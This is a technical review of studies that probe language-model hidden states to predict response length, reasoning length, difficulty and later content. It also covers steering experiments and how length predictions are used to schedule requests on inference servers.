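Once the model starts writing, the simplest way to predict the remaining length is to subtract one from the prompt-end estimate for every token it generates. Merzouk and colleagues call this the exact countdown and illustrate it with an answer that has 4, 3, 2 and then 1 tokens left. If the first estimate is 5 too high, the countdown gives 9, 8, 7 and 6, so every later estimate is also 5 too high. A probe that uses the current hidden state might give 6, 3, 4 and 1, which is off by 1 token on average.

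The Remaining Count Probe has a lower error than the constant median in all 20 combinations. Its error is lower than the countdown's by more than one token in 13 combinations, including all six with Mistral, and higher by more than one token in five. In the other two, the difference is under a token. For Llama on GSM8K, the errors are 70.2 tokens for the median, 44.0 for the countdown and 36.6 for the probe. Where the probe beats the countdown, the hidden states during the response contain information about length that the prompt-end estimate lacked. This is unsurprising, since the model has written part of the solution by then.

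The countdown can beat the probe, even though the probe has access to later states, because the countdown receives the exact number of tokens written so far, while the probe has to infer it from the hidden state. A predictor that combined the two would better test what the later states add.

The averages also give long responses more weight, because each response contributes one prediction per token. This may be why the countdown for Llama on TriviaQA is no better than the median, even though the prompt-end probe it starts from has a ratio of 0.76.

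Small differences here are unreliable. For Olmo on OpenThoughts-1k, the probe's error is 196.0 tokens, slightly worse than the countdown's 191.8. But when Merzouk and colleagues trained the same kind of probe for their transfer experiment, its error on that dataset was 178.0 tokens. The two probes' errors differ by 18 tokens, although the reported variation between random seeds is less than one token.

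They also trained two control probes on shuffled labels, again for Llama on GSM8K. One control shuffled the remaining token counts across responses, and the other shuffled them within each response. The controls' errors were 66.5 and 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for a probe trained on the unshuffled labels in the same run.

The control that shuffles the remaining counts within each response can still learn how long each response is, because shuffling doesn't change their average. But knowing the length doesn't help much in predicting the count at each token. In a 200-token response, the remaining count falls from 199 to 0, so a predictor that always outputs the average, about 100, is off by 50 tokens on average. Most of the real probe's advantage over this control therefore comes from tracking the position in the response, so the control is a weak test of foresight. The countdown is a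 better test. A countdown from the dataset's median length would also be useful because it tracks position without any information about the prompt, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Transfer between datasets

Merzouk and colleagues then tested Remaining Count Probes on datasets they were not trained on. Probes trained on ordinary questions did better than guessing the new dataset's median in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on Count or Countdown did so in only 2 of 28 cases, both with probes trained on Count and tested on Countdown.

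A probe trained on Llama's counting responses had an error of 228.9 tokens on MMLU-Pro, worse than the median baseline's 172.5. A probe trained on OpenThoughts-1k did modestly better than the median baseline on Count, with an error of 100.4 tokens compared with 117.8, but a probe trained on Count itself had an error of only 35.1.

Merzouk and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the variety of the training data. In the counting tasks, length depends on a single number in the prompt, so a probe can rely on any direction that tracks this number. Ordinary questions vary more, so the probe has to find something more general. The counting sets are also small, with 301 examples each, but this is probably not the main reason, because OpenThoughts-1k is small too. It has 800 training examples, about 500 of which remain after filtering, and for Llama its probe transfers to three of four other datasets.

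GSM8K was the hardest target, with 2 successes in 6 attempts. Its responses are fairly short and similar in length, so it is hard to predict their lengths more accurately than by always guessing the median. A probe whose predictions are consistently 50 tokens too high fails on GSM8K, even if it would pass on a dataset with more varied lengths.

These tests use probes that can track the position in the response, so they don't show whether a prediction made at the end of the prompt transfers. Newer work on scheduling provides some evidence about this.

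### The jump at "Wait"

The countdown can only fall, but the Remaining Count Probe's estimate can also rise. Merzouk and colleagues studied the token "Wait", which often begins a correction in a model's written reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B never wrote it in its GSM8K test responses, so they used a weaker model, Qwen3-4B, which wrote it 55 times across 45 of its 1,287 responses.

At these 55 "Wait" tokens, the estimate rose by 72.8 tokens on average. It fell by an average of 0.7 tokens at 5,500 control tokens, taken from similar positions in other responses with similar errors. The estimate rose at 95% of the "Wait" tokens and 48% of the controls. "Wait" had the largest average jump of the 7,938 different tokens in the responses.

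The model's internal estimate of the remaining work may rise when it finds a mistake, but a much simpler explanation is that a lot of text usually follows "Wait" in the training data. A linear probe can therefore learn to add about 70 tokens whenever the hidden state encodes "Wait" as the current token, whatever the model is about to do. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't rule this out, because its control tokens are all other tokens.

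One could check whether larger jumps among the 55 came before longer corrections, which a fixed increase in the estimate for the word would not explain. But the predictions in these responses are poor. Of the 55 cases, 53 are in the quarter of responses with the largest errors, and in the paper's illustration, the estimate rises from 71 to 277 tokens when 802 remain.

### Steering length

The probe's weights also define a direction in the hidden states, and moving the states along it might change the length of the response. Merzouk and colleagues tested this for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. At one layer, they changed the hidden state at every position during generation to

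h + α w/‖w‖

where w is the part of the Remaining Count Probe's weights that belongs to this layer, and α sets the size and sign of the push.

At layer 24, the average response had 155 tokens with α = −8, 227 without steering, and 283 with α = +8, and the average increased at every step in between. The unsteered model still assigned the text fairly high probability, and at most 2.1% of responses reached the token limit. The researchers didn't measure whether the answers were still correct, which matters because a response can become shorter by leaving out necessary calculations.

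The method worked less well at the other layers. At layer 8, a push of +4 made responses shorter, and at layer 16 the same push made 67% of responses reach the token limit. The researchers chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to +8 after seeing these results, so the experiment needs to be repeated on other data.

The experiment also lacks a control with random directions. Many directions may affect length a little, since anything that makes the end-of-response token less likely produces longer text. Merzouk and colleagues mention that positive pushes along the probe's direction lengthen responses and negative pushes shorten them. This does little to show that the direction is special, because small positive and negative pushes along any direction that affects length should have opposite effects, and half of random directions would have the expected signs by chance. A convincing control would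 show that a push along the probe's direction changes length more than pushes of the same size along, say, 50 random directions. Even that would show only that the direction can influence length, not that the model relies on it in ordinary use.

### The bias from leaving out long responses

Merzouk and colleagues exclude responses that reach the token limit, which biases their probes towards short predictions. Suppose a prompt leads to a response of 900 tokens half the time and 1,300 tokens half the time. The average is 1,100, but the probe learns to predict 900 because only the 900-token responses enter the data.

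The exclusions are too rare on GSM8K to affect the worked case above. For Llama, they remove 14 to 16% of responses on MATH and 14% of the test responses on MMLU-Pro. The errors measured on these two datasets leave out the longest responses, which are probably the hardest to predict and the ones where errors matter most. Dong and colleagues' 1,000-token limit also removes the longest responses from their length data, but they don't report how many.

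### Why servers need length predictions

A server for language models usually has more requests than it can process at once. If it takes them in order of arrival, one long request can hold up many short ones. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking.

Suppose three requests needing 500, 50 and 20 tokens arrive in that order at nearly the same time, and the server handles one at a time. In order of arrival, they finish after 500, 550 and 570 steps, or 540 on average. With the shortest first, they finish after 20, 70 and 570 steps, or 220 on average. If the server mistakenly puts the 50-token request before the 20-token one, the average is 230. A scheduler mainly needs to tell long requests from short ones, so the rank correlation between predicted and actual lengths matters more than the size of the prediction error.

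Real servers process many requests together, generating one token for each request per step, and can interrupt a request between tokens. An interrupted request still takes up memory because the server stores intermediate results for every token processed so far (the key-value cache). For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cache takes up at least 2.3 GB for a 512-token sequence.

Early predictors used a separate small model, such as BERT, to estimate the response length from the prompt's text. Shahout, Malach and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Stop Me Now*, used the hidden states of the serving model instead. Their system, TRAIL, works in four steps:

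1. BERT predicts the length from the prompt, which gives the first ordering of requests.
2. After each generated token, a small network takes a hidden state from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B and outputs probabilities for ten ranges of remaining length, from 0 to 512 tokens.
3. The system combines these probabilities with those from earlier tokens, which smooths out sudden changes.
4. The scheduler gives priority to the requests with the least predicted work left, but stops interrupting a request once it has generated 80% of its initially predicted length.

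The last rule limits how many nearly finished requests sit in memory. When the researchers allowed interruptions throughout, latency was higher.

On Alpaca requests, the system's mean latency was 1.66 to 2.01 times lower than vLLM's, a widely used serving system, and its mean time to first token was 1.76 to 24.07 times lower. Part of this gain came from the scheduling rule, since a version that used only BERT's predictions also beat vLLM.

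Shahout and colleagues also report that their refined predictions had an error 2.66 times lower than BERT's. The refined predictions use the response written so far, while BERT sees only the prompt, so the comparison isn't a fair test of what the prompt-end state contains. Their predictor is an MLP with 512 hidden units and about 2.1 million weights, although both their paper and *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) call it a linear classifier. The result therefore doesn't show that length is linearly decodable.

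### Combining layers and prompt tokens

Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025), in *When Will the Tokens End?*, tried to improve on this by combining eight layers. They treat each layer's hidden state as a node in a graph, and a small graph network passes information between the nodes before predicting the remaining length. Compared with their version of Shahout and colleagues' predictor, this reduced the error across all positions in the responses from 15.3 to 9.5 tokens for Gemma-7B, from 18.4 to 13.6 for Mistral-7B and from 27.8 to 25.4 for Llama-3-8B.

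The graph may not be necessary. For Llama, predicting from the eight states joined into one vector gave an error of 24.9 tokens, slightly lower than the graph network's, but used about ten times as many weights. The study used only 1,000 prompts, most responses had at most 150 tokens, and it has no baseline that predicts the same length for every prompt, so it is hard to judge how good an error of 9.5 tokens is.

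Piotrowski and colleagues also report relative errors, which look wrong. For Gemma, they give an average relative error of 0.0048, or about half a percent, but an average error of 9.5 tokens could be that small only if the remaining lengths were around 2,000 tokens.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, combine the states of all prompt tokens. The weight of token i is

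exp(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Hⱼ)

where Hᵢ is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at that position, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. For three tokens with entropies of 0, 1 and 3, the weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so the most uncertain position dominates.

For Qwen2.5-7B, this gave an average error of 103.5 tokens across three kinds of task, compared with 126.6 when the predictor used only the last prompt token. Most of the difference came from tasks with long texts, where the error was 81.6 tokens compared with 135.4. On reasoning tasks, it was 133.6 compared with 139.1. In long prompts, the last token's state may therefore lack some of the information about length that other positions carry.

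The paper also reports predictions of response length for GPT-4 and Claude-2. Their hidden states are not public, so the predictor must have used another model's states. The predictor still had a lower error than seven competing methods. If another model's states can predict GPT-4's response lengths, then good predictions don't require access to the responding model's plan.

### A linear probe in a working server

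In *LEAP*, Yan, Zhong and Li (2026) returned to the simplest design, a linear probe on the last prompt token's state at one late layer. The probe has 4,097 weights for an 8-billion-parameter model. It predicts the square root of the response length, and the system squares this prediction to get the length.

Predicting the square root of the response length is a compromise between predicting the length itself and predicting its logarithm. If a probe minimises squared errors in tokens, a few very long responses dominate its training. If it predicts the logarithm, an error of e tokens on a response of L tokens adds about e²/L² to the loss, so a 10-token error counts 100 times less at 1,000 tokens than at 100. With the square root, the error adds about e²/(4L) and counts only 10 times less. In tests on Qwen3-8B, the logarithm gave the lowest error on short responses, plain token counts gave the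 lowest on long ones, and the square root did best overall.

They compared the probe with earlier predictors on three datasets of user requests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B below show the mean error in tokens before the slash and the Spearman correlation after it.

| Predictor | Input | Alpaca | ShareGPT | LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (Yan and colleagues) | last prompt token's state | 63.0 / 0.942 | 145.7 / 0.850 | 105.0 / 0.922 |
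| MLP (Shahout and colleagues) | average of prompt states | 67.9 / 0.933 | 160.2 / 0.808 | 135.1 / 0.841 |
| Separate small model (SSJF) | prompt text | 98.1 / 0.865 | 196.0 / 0.699 | 149.6 / 0.785 |
| Entropy weighting (Xie and colleagues) | weighted prompt states | 202.2 / 0.462 | 276.2 / 0.101 | 287.8 / 0.268 |

The linear probe also came first for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on all three datasets. This is good evidence that a weighted sum of the prompt-end state's entries can rank responses by length. The results also offer a partial comparison with a model that reads the prompt but doesn't write the response, since SSJF is such a model and does clearly worse.

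But SSJF has only about 110 million parameters, so it probably extracts less information from the prompts than an 8-billion-parameter model does. Predicting Llama's response lengths from Qwen's hidden states would better distinguish the two explanations. SSJF's correlations, from 0.70 to 0.87, also show how well a small model can predict the ranking from the text.

Entropy weighting does far worse here than in Xie and colleagues' own tests. There it beat Shahout and colleagues' predictor on average, although that predictor had the lower error on reasoning tasks for two of the Qwen models. The datasets differ, and each team ran its competitors' methods itself, so an independent comparison would help.

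Yan and colleagues measured latency per token on a server handling ShareGPT requests. This is the time from a request's arrival to its completion, divided by the length of the response. It averaged 251.0 milliseconds when the server handled requests in order of arrival, 75.6 when it ordered them by the lengths the best text-based predictor gave, and 63.6 when it used the linear probe's predictions. Most of the gain therefore came from ordering requests by predicted length, and the probe's better predictions added a smaller amount. Long requests waited longer than they would have in order of arrival. These figures come from single runs on a shared machine.

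With the linear probe on ShareGPT, updating the prediction at every token lowered the average error from 154.6 to 142.0 tokens but raised the server's mean response time by 9.4%. Counting down from the estimate made at the end of the prompt therefore worked better for scheduling, even though Merzouk and colleagues found that later states usually contain additional information about length.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether a prompt-end probe transfers to other datasets. It was trained on LMSYS conversations with Qwen3-8B and still ranked responses by length well on Alpaca and competition maths. On Aya, a set of non-English requests, its Spearman correlation was only 0.498.

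Their system can correct this while it runs. Whenever eight more requests have finished, it updates the weights θ to minimise

(θ − θ₀)ᵀ A₀ (θ − θ₀) + Σⱼ (uⱼ · θ − √Lⱼ)²

where θ₀ are the original weights, uⱼ is the prompt-end state of finished request j (with an added 1 for the constant), and Lⱼ is the length of its response. The matrix A₀ comes from the original training data and makes changes costly in directions where that data was informative. The first term therefore keeps the weights near the old ones, and the second fits the new lengths.

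With these updates, the correlation on Aya rose from 0.498 to 0.820. The prompt-end states for non-English requests must already have contained much of the information about response length, but the original weights extracted it poorly. If a single direction for length worked equally well in every language, the weights would not have needed this correction.

### Uncertain lengths and other sources of predictions

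Because models sample their responses, the same prompt can produce responses of different lengths, and a single predicted length can mislead a scheduler. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) finds that lengths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with very long responses rare but not negligible, and proposes giving lower priority to requests that risk one. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) also treats the lengths of possible responses to one prompt as heavy-tailed.

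For example, suppose request A always needs 200 tokens, and request B needs 100 tokens nine times out of ten and 1,500 tokens otherwise. A scheduler that uses medians runs B first because its median is 100, even though its mean is 240. If the server handles one request at a time without interruptions, the average finishing time is 340 steps when B runs first and 320 when A does. A probe that predicts only the median length can't distinguish B from a request that always needs 100 tokens.

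Many servers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft network proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OUTLETS*, predict response length from the draft network's internal states rather than the large model's. On a heavily loaded system, scheduling with these predictions reduced the 99th-percentile latency of short requests by 34.8%.

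## Predicting how long a model will reason

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their reasoning between special opening and closing markers before they answer. This reasoning usually makes up most of the response, so it largely determines the response's length.

The number of tokens in the thinking phase is easy to confuse with the number of steps in a worked solution or the difficulty of the problem. For example, in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked a 32-billion-parameter model to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. This is easy because the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to −1, and a worked solution needs only two or three steps. But the model wrote 2,253 tokens because it kept confirming the answer of −50 by other methods.

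On most problems the three quantities rise together, so a probe trained to predict one of them may really be reading another.

### Numbered steps

Dong and colleagues also predicted the number of marked steps (at most eight) in solutions to maths problems, with results similar to those for length. The correlations were strong for instruction-tuned models and weaker for base models. They stayed strong across datasets, although the predictions became less accurate. These scores also cover predictions from states partway through solutions.

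The result is harder to interpret because it is unclear which "MATH" dataset the researchers used. A program generated the problems in DeepMind's set from templates, so the template may largely determine the number of steps, and a probe could do well just by recognising the template. However, the worked examples in the prompt for base models look like competition problems (one asks for a + b given that a piecewise function is continuous), so the researchers may have used the competition set instead.

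The number of steps also depends on how a model tends to divide its solutions. In one problem, Randy has 60 mango trees and 5 less than half as many coconut trees, and the task is to find the total. This takes three small calculations, but the model's response begins with "Step 1: Write down the information", which counts as a step but involves no calculation. A probe for step counts therefore predicts a number that depends on both the problem's structure and how the model usually presents its solutions.

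### Predicting thinking tokens

Sheng and colleagues predicted how many tokens QwQ-32B and four "R1-Distill" models would generate in the thinking phase. These four are Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The questions came from MATH, a dataset of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. The researchers trained the probes on 90% of the questions and tested them on the other 10%.

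The probe reads the hidden state at the marker that opens the thinking phase, which is the last token of the prompt. It is linear, and its weights w and constant b minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + α Σₖ |wₖ|

where yᵢ is the number of thinking tokens for question i and α = 10. The second term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, which reduces overfitting.

The correlation between predicted and actual token counts exceeded 0.8 for all five models, and predictions from deeper layers were more accurate. The researchers later added a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and its correlation was about 0.85. They conclude that the models plan the amount of reasoning before they start.

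There is no surface baseline, and no comparison with the dataset's own difficulty levels. Difficulty alone could produce a correlation this high. Suppose, for illustration, that problems at levels 1 to 5 need 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens within each level. A probe that predicts only the average for each problem's level would then have a correlation of 0.82 with the true counts. Reporting the probe's correlation separately for each level would show how well it predicts token counts among problems of the same difficulty.

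### A direction from easy to hard

The same paper looks for a direction in the hidden states that controls the amount of reasoning. For each level i from 2 to 5, the researchers average the prompt-end states of all questions at that level and subtract the average for level 1:

rᵢ = mean(h at level i) − mean(h at level 1)

This gives four vectors per layer. They point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99 in the layer where they agree most (1 means the same direction). Some similarity is unavoidable because all four are computed by subtracting the same level-1 average. But the vectors also get longer as the level rises, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the model uses. An unusual level 1 could explain the shared direction but not this increase in length, so the levels seem to lie roughly along a line.

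The paper calls these "pre-allocation vectors", but it calculates them using only difficulty labels, without token counts, so they are difficulty vectors. The question is whether the model uses them to allocate reasoning.

As further evidence, the researchers feed the vectors to their length probe and find that it usually predicts a positive number of tokens. This adds very little. For a linear probe, w · rᵢ is exactly the average prediction at level i minus the average prediction at level 1. It has to be positive for any probe that predicts longer reasoning for harder questions. (Their calculation also adds the constant b, which doesn't belong there, because adding r to a state changes the prediction by w · r alone.)

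### Adding and subtracting the direction

The steering experiment is stronger evidence. Sheng and colleagues average the four vectors into one vector r per layer and change the hidden states to

h + λr

with λ between −0.2 and 0.2. On maths problems, negative values shortened the thinking phase and usually lowered accuracy, while positive values lengthened it. The final answer after the thinking phase stayed about the same length.

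They also tried the vectors on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and on a task that involves predicting the output of a piece of code. The table shows some of the results, with the average number of thinking tokens before the slash and accuracy after it.

| Model and task | λ = −0.2 | λ = 0 | λ = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, science | 1,022 / 5.7% | 6,998 / 33.9% | 8,380 / 40.3% |
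| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, science | 886 / 15.4% | 6,366 / 50.8% | 5,137 / 50.2% |
| QwQ-32B, science | 6,490 / 48.4% | 8,088 / 60.6% | 9,863 / 55.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, code | 1,972 / 26.3% | 4,682 / 8.7% | 10,482 / 0.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, code | 231 / 52.1% | 1,202 / 79.5% | 3,466 / 86.0% |

Subtracting the vector shortens the reasoning in all five rows, and adding it lengthens the reasoning in four. The exception is the 14B model, whose reasoning gets shorter on the science questions, as it also does on a code-writing task.

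Some of the drops in accuracy are too large for less reasoning to explain. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, but the 7B model scored 5.7% with λ = −0.2. Many of its responses probably contained no usable answer. On code, by contrast, the smallest model's accuracy fell when it generated more tokens. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to overlong responses that stop following the instructions or get cut off.

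Moderate positive steering raised accuracy on three maths benchmarks in 14 of 15 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. The gains were at most 0.8 percentage points on two of the benchmarks and reached 5.8 points on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so with eight responses to each, a gain of 5.8 points is 14 more correct responses out of 240. If the researchers chose λ after seeing these scores, part of the gain comes from picking the best of several runs.

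Sheng and colleagues added the vector at every layer and every position, including those of tokens the model had already written, so the experiment doesn't isolate the state at the end of the prompt. The results would look the same if the model formed no plan in advance and instead computed at each token whether to continue. Adding the vector only at the end of the prompt would test the claim directly. Sheng and colleagues also didn't compare their vector with random vectors of the same magnitude, and neither did Merzouk and colleagues, who steered ordinary response length.

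### The marker that ends the thinking phase

The proposed mechanism is that the vector changes how likely the model is to produce the marker that closes the thinking phase. Subtracting the vector raises this marker's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities), and adding the vector lowers it. The vector changes this logit much more than the logits of random tokens or of the marker that ends the whole text.

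Even a small change to the closing marker's logit can greatly change the length of the thinking phase, because the model could stop at any token. If the marker has probability 0.001 at each token, the thinking phase lasts 1,000 tokens on average. Lowering the marker's logit by 0.69 roughly halves that probability and doubles the average to 2,000 tokens.

Sheng and colleagues tested whether the marker's logit is all that matters by multiplying it by a constant γ without steering. With γ = 0.8, the 7B model wrote 11,309 thinking tokens instead of 3,393 and got every question wrong. With γ = 2, it wrote 1,013, but its final answers grew from 386 to 5,795 tokens and its accuracy fell from 92.2% to 56.2%. For the 14B model, γ = 2 changed almost nothing. The researchers infer that the change in the logit results from planning rather than causing it.

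This inference is weak because multiplying a logit is a crude intervention. If the marker has a logit of 30 where the model would normally stop, γ = 0.8 reduces it to 24, which divides the marker's odds relative to any other token by about 400. Adding a small constant to the marker's logit at every token would imitate the steering much better. If that changed the length just as smoothly and kept accuracy the same, the vector might only make the closing marker more or less likely.

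### Detecting and reducing overthinking

The paper suggests two uses for its findings, one of which is detecting overthinking (needlessly long reasoning) before it starts. The researchers took 100 ordinary questions and made a second version of each with an attack designed to cause overthinking. The length probe predicted clearly longer reasoning for the attacked versions.

But the attack changes the text of the prompt, so the probe may only be detecting the added material, which a simple text classifier might also detect. A better test would use questions that trigger overthinking on their own, such as the sum from 1 to −100. Predicted length alone also wouldn't distinguish needless reasoning from necessary reasoning, because 8,000 tokens is excessive for that sum but reasonable for an olympiad problem.

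The other use is shortening the reasoning on easy questions. On 100 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU and on level-1 maths problems, negative steering reduced token counts considerably while accuracy held up. Given the collapse on the science questions, a system would have to identify the easy questions beforehand. The researchers present both uses as possibilities that need more work.

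The paper lists two limitations, that it tries only linear probes and that it uses mostly Qwen models. Adding a Llama model partly addresses the second, although that model reacted so strongly to steering that the experiments on it used values of λ ten times smaller. The restriction to linear probes seems more like a strength, since a more powerful probe could compute the length itself. The missing baselines are a bigger problem than either limitation.

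### How well hidden states encode difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes to predict difficulty on up to 60 models. One dataset, E2H-AMC, contains American competition problems with difficulty scores calculated from students' results. The researchers sampled 500 problems, trained on 400 and tested on the other 100, and rotated the split so that every problem was in a test set once. The best probe had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the students' scores, and no model's best probe was below 0.82. (They picked the best layer and token position by the same test scores, so these numbers are slightly too high.)

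Many of the models don't have a thinking phase. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, scored 0.860, and the R1-Distill model that DeepSeek built from it scored 0.871. Almost all of the information about difficulty was therefore there before the model learned to write long reasoning, so it can't have developed as a plan for the thinking phase. A probe trained on token counts could pick up the same information.

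On GSM8K, where the difficulty scores come from the success rates of language models, the best correlation was only 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode difficulty for humans better than difficulty for language models. That may be true, but the two sets also contain different problems, and GSM8K's school problems probably vary less in difficulty, which makes them harder to rank.

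They also steered one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, along its difficulty direction. Pushing towards "hard" made the output longer, as in Sheng and colleagues' experiment. But accuracy mostly fell, and it rose when they pushed towards "easy". In one of their examples, the unsteered model repeats a single word until it reaches the token limit, so longer output from this model often isn't more reasoning. In both experiments, a direction built from difficulty labels affected length, as one would expect if perceived difficulty influences when the models stop.

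Part of the difficulty signal comes from the words of the problem. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found that word frequencies alone predict the students' scores on E2H-AMC with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for linear probes and 0.15 for prompt length. MLP probes never did better than linear ones on this task, which suggests that Sheng and colleagues lost little by using only linear probes.

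### The first word of the reasoning

A length probe could also succeed just by detecting which word the reasoning will start with. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three R1-Distill models that Sheng and colleagues had also used. On competition maths, these models almost always begin their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Reasoning that starts with "Okay" or "Alright" is much longer on average, even when the researchers force the model to begin with a given word.

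They then changed only the first word of existing reasoning, kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue. When the reasoning opened with "Okay" or "Alright", the 7B model normally wrote another 2,796 tokens. Replacing that word with "First" reduced this to 1,859, and accuracy barely changed (87.8% instead of 88.6%). Replacing "To" or "First" with "Okay" raised the remaining length from 240 to 1,104 tokens. The effect was weaker on programming tasks, where replacing a word that usually precedes long reasoning with one that usually precedes short reasoning cut the remaining length by only 5 to 13%.

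The first word keeps its influence partly because later positions attend to it. The researchers found the positions where changing the first word most altered the model's next-token probabilities, then blocked those positions from attending to the first word. This reduced the gap in length between "First" and "Okay" openings by 51 to 96%.

Since the model generates the first word from the prompt-end state, a probe can predict length partly by reading whether "Okay" or "To" is more likely. Sheng and colleagues' steering may also work partly by changing the first word. In the arithmetic example, the unsteered reasoning begins with "Okay" and the shortened version with "First". Strong negative steering also lowered the logit of "Alright" by 0.20. It changed the logit of "Wait", the word at which Merzouk and colleagues' length estimates jumped, by less than a millionth.

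*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a difficulty probe with a predictor that uses only the entropy of the first token's distribution, and the probe does much better. But entropy measures how uncertain the first token is, not which token is likely. It is about the same whether the model gives 90% probability to "Okay" or to "To". To prevent a length probe from relying on the likely first word, one could make every response start with the same word and train the probe again.

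### The same question at different effort settings

Separating an intended amount of reasoning from perceived difficulty requires cases where the amount changes but the difficulty doesn't. Some reasoning models have an effort setting that makes such cases possible. For example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B can answer the same question with low, medium or high effort.

Lugoloobi and colleagues ran this model at all three effort settings on E2H-AMC. Linear probes predicted the students' difficulty scores about equally well at each setting, with correlations of 0.84, 0.83 and 0.83, although probes for the model's own success rate got worse as effort rose. The model also tended to reason longer on problems that students found harder. A length probe could therefore use information about difficulty at every setting.

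Their probes predict difficulty and success, but the same setup would work for length. One could train a length probe only on medium-effort responses and apply it to the same questions at low and high effort. If its predictions stay the same while the actual lengths change, it is detecting difficulty or another property of the question. If its predictions fall and rise by about as much as the actual lengths, the state contains something closer to an intended length. Training at a single setting matters because the prompt includes the setting, and a probe trained on all three could just learn to add 3,000 tokens whenever it detects the word "high".

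Existing data would allow a cheaper test, the partial correlation, which measures how strongly predictions p and lengths y are related once difficulty d is held constant:

(r_py − r_pd · r_yd) / √((1 − r_pd²)(1 − r_yd²))

Suppose a probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.84 with reasoning length. If difficulty has a correlation of 0.93 with the predictions and 0.90 with reasoning length, the partial correlation between predictions and reasoning length, controlling for difficulty, is 0.02. The predictions then add almost no information about reasoning length beyond what difficulty provides. If the two correlations with difficulty are instead 0.70 and 0.60, the partial correlation is 0.74. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* uses the same method to test its difficulty probe and finds that the probe still predicts difficulty when prompt length and topic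 are held constant.

Another approach is to use problems where the length of a model's reasoning does not match their difficulty. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch to solve mazes by writing out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. They measured each maze's difficulty exactly, by the number of operations A* needs to solve it. The length of the model's working correlated with difficulty on mazes like those in training, but not on mazes with a different structure. On empty grids, the easiest problems, the model sometimes reached the 32,000-token limit without finding a path.

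A probe that predicted these lengths from the prompt could not be detecting the true difficulty. It might instead detect that a maze looks unfamiliar, which Palod and colleagues think drives the length. When a model loops until it reaches the token limit, even a perfect prediction of the length would not show how much reasoning the model had planned.

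## Predicting characters and answers that appear later in the response

A probe for a content attribute, such as the animal in a story or the letter of an answer, has to predict something specific that the model hasn't written yet. In both of Dong and colleagues' content tasks, however, the prompt already narrows the possibilities a great deal.

### The animal in the story

In the story task, the model reads an opening sentence and writes a second one that introduces a new animal. For both chat and base models, probes predicted the animal with F1 scores clearly above 0.25, the score for guessing at random among the four animals. The paper shows the probes' scores only in charts.

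Random guessing is a weak baseline, because the opening sentence can make one animal more likely than others. The model is more likely to add a frog than an owl if the story opens with a boy sitting by a pond, while an opening about the moon rising over a forest makes the owl more likely. The word "new" in the instruction also makes the model less likely to choose an animal that the opening already mentions.

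A predictor can score well above chance using only such clues, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 stories about a frog, 100 about an owl, 100 about a dog and 100 about a rabbit, and each animal has its own kind of clue word, such as words about water for the frog. For each animal, 40 of the 100 openings contain the right clue, 15 contain a clue for one of the other animals, and 45 contain none. A predictor that follows the clue if there is one, and otherwise guesses at random, gets 40 + 45/4 ≈ 51 of every 100 stories right. It scores 0.51, about twice the chance level of 0.25.

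Dong and colleagues do not report results for a classifier that predicts the animal from the words of the opening sentence alone, which would be a surface baseline for this task. They also do not report results for a small language model fine-tuned on the openings, which would be a stronger baseline because it could also use word order and meaning.

Similar openings could also inflate the scores. In the paper's prompts, one TinyStories opening is about Lily and Ben going on walks, and another is about Lila and Ben playing in the park. If stories like these usually go on to include a squirrel, a probe can learn this from the training set and use it on near-copies in the test set. The researchers don't mention keeping similar openings together in either the training set or the test set.

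Probes trained on TinyStories also scored above chance on ROCStories, though lower than on TinyStories. This makes memorised openings less likely to explain the whole result, but clues such as the pond can also transfer between the collections. Training the text classifier on one collection and testing it on the other would show how much of the transfer such clues can explain.

A harder test would use story openings that two models continue with different animals, such as a fox for Llama and an owl for Qwen. The opening is the same for both models, so a text classifier can tell the two continuations apart only by learning each model's general preferences. If a probe on Llama's states predicts Llama's choice on such openings, and a probe on Qwen's states can't, then Llama's states contain information specific to its own response.

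### The letter after the explanation

One question in the multiple-choice task is where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. The options are a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. The model first explained that he would go to a populated area, then chose B.

The probes beat the five-option chance level of 0.20 on both datasets, including when trained on one and tested on the other. But questions in the published SocialIQA dataset have only three options, so unless Dong and colleagues added two more, the chance level for that dataset is 0.33.

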